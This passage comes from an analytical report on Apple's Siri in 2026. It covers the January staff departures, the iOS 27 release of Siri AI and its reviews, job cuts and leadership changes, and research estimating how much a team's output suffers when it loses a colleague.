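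The agreement may even have made Zirui Wang's experience more useful. Wang was the second author of Apple's 2024 report on its models and a co-author of ToolSandbox, which tests how well a model uses software tools over the course of a conversation. Siri needs this ability to book something or send a message, and a company that buys a model needs a way to check that the model has it. General benchmarks are little help. Human grading isn't simple either, since Apple found that its graders disagreed on 20 to 30% of the answers they compared.

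The agreement with Google reduced Apple's need to train the largest models, but Apple still needed people who could design small models, adapt the ones Google supplied and judge the results. The four researchers had experience in all three. Because they had trained models themselves, they would also have had a better idea of where Google's were likely to fail.

Other people at Apple had some of the same knowledge. Pang and Nan Du, two of the nine people who wrote the paper behind Core Advanced, had left by September 2025, and Apple still turned the paper's idea into a product. The January departures came only about four months before Apple presented AFM 3, when much of the work was probably done. The next generation will be a better test of how much Apple can do without the people who left in January.

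## What happened to Siri and its team later in 2026

When the five people left, Apple was planning to release two new versions of Siri in 2026. Gurman described both in his article on the departures, which MacRumors summarised in *Apple Still Preparing Two New Versions of Siri as Some Employees Leave*. The first, a more personal Siri that ran on Gemini, was due in March or April with iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system. It would have the abilities Apple had announced in June 2024, such as drawing on a user's own information, understanding what is on the screen and doing more inside apps. The second would come with iOS 27 and turn Siri into a full chatbot. Gurman expected the chatbot to be "competitive with Gemini 3" and much more capable than the spring version.

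### What Apple released

Apple never released the spring version on its own. On 8 June Apple (2026) presented Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that combined the personal features and the chatbot. Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September, according to the company's list of announcements. Compared with the January plan, the chatbot was on time and the personal features were five or six months late.

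Apple says Siri AI can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. If someone texts about a potluck, the user can discuss what to bring with Siri and then add a recipe to Notes. Siri AI also answers questions using the web, keeps past conversations in its own app, and can use the camera, for instance to help split a bill. When it drafts an email, it can imitate the way the user normally writes to the recipient.

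Apple still called Siri AI a beta, or test version, when it reached the public, as Gizmodo's *Here's when you can finally download iOS 27 and Siri AI* noted. Many people could not use it, and some features were missing for everyone.

| What users lacked in September | Reason |
|---|---|
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU | A dispute between Apple and EU regulators |
| Siri AI in China | Regulatory requirements, according to Apple |
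| Siri AI in languages other than English | A gradual rollout, with five more languages planned for October |
| Siri AI on the standard iPhone 15 and older phones | Not given, but probably the memory and chips the models need |
| Unlimited use of every feature | Some features rely on powerful server models |
| Tasks with several steps inside Apple's apps | Still in development, reportedly due in December |
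| The same in other companies' apps | Still in development, reportedly due in 2027 |

9to5Mac reported the language plan and the usage limits in its coverage of Apple's September event. Apple said most of its paid iCloud+ storage plans would have higher limits. It added languages on 26 October, as planned.

The EU dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. Apple complains in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. This is only Apple's account, but the company did offer Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro in the EU, so unfinished software can't have been the main obstacle there.

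### How reviewers judged it

Almost everyone who tested Siri AI thought it was much better than the old Siri. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the two on everyday tasks over a couple of weeks in the summer. In one test, the reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, asked what other alarms were set for around that time, and then said to turn those on too, and Siri understood which alarms the reviewer meant. The reviewer thought the main improvement was this ability to follow a conversation, but found that a couple of the features Apple had promoted most still worked badly.

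Cult of Mac (2026) tried the demonstrations from Apple's June presentation on the reviewer's own messages and files, and Siri did as well as it had for Apple in nearly all of them. This is significant because Apple had spent months advertising the 2024 version of these features before they worked. The technology journalist Joanna Stern also reviewed the first beta very favourably after using it for a week, according to 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI*. Mayo (2026), in *The New Siri AI*, wrote that the new version "wipes the floor with old Siri" and was good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use, despite some bugs.

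Others were less enthusiastic. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called the assistant "practical but plain". Federico Viticci, who writes annual reviews of Apple's software for MacStories, thought Apple's approach made sense for ordinary users but referred to Siri AI's "(many) current flaws".

Some of those flaws remained after the public release. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) wrote in early November that Siri was better than before but still clearly in testing, with bugs that affected how and when it worked. Later that month, Gurman complained of slow responses, limited support for other companies' apps and dictation that had become worse, according to MacTechNews' *Gurman über Siri-Entlassungen und Probleme hinter den Kulissen* (2026).

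Gurman's view of dictation seems to contradict Apple's tests, in which graders clearly preferred the new system to the old one. Both could be right, because the improved dictation needs one of Apple's most capable devices, and a system that does well on test recordings may still annoy someone who uses it every day.

Reviewers disagreed more about how Siri AI compared with its rivals. In June, Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) pointed out that competitors had moved on to agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction*, a round-up of early tests, also called Siri two years late but suggested that Apple was now only six months behind. Five months later, Quintet's *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress* (2026) called Siri "woefully underpowered" next to agents such as Meta's Muse.

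AppleInsider's *iOS 26 review one year later* had argued in May that starting late might turn out to be one of Apple's biggest victories, because other companies had done the hard early work. This is more plausible for the chatbot than for agents. Apple could get much of what a chatbot needs from Google, but an agent also has to operate iPhone apps, and for that Apple depends on its own engineers and the apps' developers.

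None of these reviews is a controlled test, and most describe beta versions. But reviewers with quite different attitudes to Apple agreed that Siri had improved a lot, so that conclusion is fairly safe. How far Siri trails its rivals depends on the rival and the task.

### Job cuts and changes at the top

Most of the later news about Siri's staff covered either jobs Apple cut or a manager who might choose to leave. Only the manager's possible exit resembles the January departures.

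In April, Gurman reported that Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri, was thinking about leaving but would probably stay until the overhaul was finished (as cited in Rechsteiner, 2026). The same month, Tim Cook announced that he would step down as chief executive in September (Michigan Public, 2026).

In August Apple cut more than 200 jobs. About 100 were in Siri and other software teams and another 100 were in the Vision Pro organisation, according to unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg and summarised in Pavithran's *Major shift towards AI*. Apple also reorganised its Intelligent Systems Experience team, which works on AI features across its devices. The company confirmed that it was "realigning" some teams and said it would also create new roles, but gave no figures.

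The Siri cuts were connected with the assistant's new technical design, which made some jobs unnecessary and required others. Apple made the Vision Pro cuts because the headset had sold poorly and the company wanted to put more into smart glasses. It largely shut down the group working on games and reduced the one making immersive video, as MacRumors' *Apple Guts Vision Pro Gaming and Immersive Video Teams, Trims Siri Staff* (2026) describes.

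Apple cut roughly 100 jobs in Siri and software, more than four times the 22 departures listed earlier. Adding the two figures would be a mistake, because Apple had decided it could do without the jobs it cut but may have badly wanted to keep the skills of someone who left for Google. The cuts might have prompted some remaining staff to look elsewhere, though no report connects a particular resignation with them.

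John Ternus took over from Cook at the start of September, two weeks before the release of Siri AI. On 8 November Gurman reported that Ternus had met privately with Craig Federighi, the head of software, and urged him to be more ambitious about AI. According to Quintet's summary, Ternus was frustrated with Apple's caution while competitors were introducing assistants that could work independently. Federighi had reportedly been more sceptical because he was concerned about privacy, security and AI's wider effects. Some employees also complained that his management style discouraged competing ideas, but he had helped finish the new Siri after years of delay.

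According to the same newsletter, Rockwell might give up running Siri during 2027 or leave Apple. Rechsteiner reports that Amar Subramanya, the vice president of AI, and Sebastien Marineau would probably split Rockwell's duties. Marineau reports to Federighi, and some people at Apple apparently see him as Federighi's possible successor.

Someone who is reported to be considering leaving may still stay. Rechsteiner compares Rockwell to Johny Srouji, whose possible departure Gurman reported in December 2025. Srouji contradicted the report in a memo to staff and is now Apple's chief hardware officer. Gurman may still have been right that Srouji had thought about leaving, since Apple reportedly gave him a large pay package to stay. As of early December 2026, Rockwell still appears to be in charge of Siri.

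Two weeks after the report on Ternus, Gurman said that Apple's recent layoffs had affected people working on Siri's older infrastructure and spared its newer AI systems, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026) and MacTechNews. MacTechNews gives no number or date, so these may be the August cuts or a later round. Either way, they look like the result of replacing an old system, and MacTechNews warns against reading them as a retreat from AI. Apple presumably can't dismiss everyone who understands the old Siri yet, because people with older iPhones and iPhone owners in the EU still use it.

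Gurman also reported that employees had noticed little change in how Apple works, despite its efforts to speed up development and spread big releases over the year. Federighi's division schedules work across a series of releases labelled A to G. By late summer or early autumn, the division has often roughly settled what will be in the major update due a year later. MacTechNews thinks this suits ordinary operating system features but is a handicap in AI, where a competitor can make a large advance in the meantime.

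The next improvements to Siri, due in iOS 27.3, include organising tabs in Safari, editing messages and carrying out several actions in Photos. Gurman expected Apple's own apps to support such tasks as early as December and other companies' apps to follow in the spring of 2027. A more independent agent is probably at least a year away.

### What the January departures could have caused

Most of the delay to the new Siri came before January 2026. Apple released the personal features 27 months after announcing them, and almost 20 of those months had passed when the departures became public. At that point, Apple planned to release the features in another two or three months, so the departures could have caused only the slip from spring to September.

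Even that delay may have had other causes. Apple and Google had just announced their agreement, and fitting new models into an old and complicated assistant may have taken longer than Apple hoped. Apple may also have seen little point in releasing one new Siri in spring and replacing it with a much better one in autumn.

The departures could also have made Siri worse without delaying it. Of the five, Stuart Bowers's departure is the most likely to have had this effect. Since the spring of 2025 he had been responsible for data and for how Siri decides what to do with a request. In Siri AI, a component that Apple calls the "system orchestrator" connects the assistant with its search index and its tools for using apps, which sounds close to Bowers's area. Reviewers complained about related problems, such as inconsistent behaviour and limited control of apps.

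But this does not show that his exit was to blame. Many other people worked on those parts of Siri, and some of the weaknesses depend on people outside Apple. For example, Siri can use personal information in another company's app only if that company has connected the app to Apple's search system.

The connection is weaker for the four researchers because Siri AI relies on models that Apple built with Google's help, though the researchers could still have helped to adapt those models. No report links Zirui Wang's exit to the late arrival of multi-step tasks, though Wang's work on testing how models use software tools could suggest a connection. Wang and Bowers moved to Google DeepMind, so Apple may have benefited indirectly from their work there.

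Apple's planning calendar also suggests that the January departures don't explain what Siri AI lacks. If Gurman's description applies to iOS 27, Apple had roughly chosen its main features by the early autumn of 2025, several months earlier. The plan for 2026 may never have included an agent that could work independently. The calendar can't have been completely rigid, though, because Apple announced its agreement with Google later.

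Other gaps resulted from the dispute with the EU and the lack of approval in China, and keeping the five employees who left would not have resolved either one.

The exits of 2025 are a more plausible cause. The Foundation Models team was still competing to supply Siri's main model when Ruoming Pang and several colleagues left that summer, and losing them must have made it harder for the team to catch up. But Apple was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before Pang's departure became public, so those exits can't have started its search for an outside supplier.

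Nobody can observe the Siri that Apple would have released if the five had stayed, so the effect of their departure is hard to measure. Comparing Siri before and after January doesn't help, because Apple also changed the models, merged two planned releases and got a new chief executive that year. Rivals are of little help as a comparison, since none was rebuilding a 15-year-old assistant under similar conditions. Apple's internal records might show whether the five's tasks were delayed more than other tasks, but the company is unlikely to publish them.

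### What studies of lost colleagues suggest

Economists who study the loss of a colleague face the same problem. People often resign because a project is going badly, so a fall in the team's output after they leave may have the same cause as the resignation. Economists can avoid this problem by studying people who died unexpectedly, because their deaths usually had nothing to do with how well the team was doing.

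Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang used this method in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly or early while still active, and compared their co-authors with similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator in this way. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on similar ideas than for those who had worked nearby, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing practical help.

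Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied a group closer to Apple's engineers in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). They used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to compare the co-inventors of people who died early with similar inventors whose collaborators survived. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The researchers attribute it to the value people build up by working together for a long time, which a newcomer of equal ability can't immediately replace.

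If Apple had three months of work left on the spring version of Siri at the end of January, and losing the researchers immediately cut everyone else's output by 15%, the work would take about three and a half months, a delay of roughly two weeks. If the team had 50 people and also lost the work of the four who left, it would take a little under four months. Siri's personal features arrived more than four months after the end of April, when the three months would have ended, so an effect of this size would explain only a small part of the delay.

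This calculation favors the brain-drain view in one respect, because the 15% is the loss after eight years for people who had worked closely with the inventor, and most of Apple's staff had not worked that closely with any of the four. Some of their closest colleagues, such as Pang, had already left. But most of the people who wrote *MM1* are not among the reported departures, so some people still at Apple probably missed Yang's or Zirui Wang's help.

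The studies also differ from Apple's situation in ways that make the company's loss harder to judge. Unlike researchers who die, those who resign can usually hand over unfinished work and may still be willing to give advice within the limits of confidentiality, but they can help a competitor or recruit former colleagues. Papers and patents are also imperfect proxies for a finished product, because a company can hire a replacement or move people from another project when a deadline is close.

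The averages in these studies are least informative about a manager like Bowers. A software release often depends on a few decisions that everyone else is waiting for, and if the person who normally makes them leaves, a whole group can lose weeks even though each engineer is as productive as before. Bowers's exit could have delayed Siri by more than the averages suggest if he was making such decisions when he left, but it may have caused hardly any delay if Rockwell or another manager was making them.
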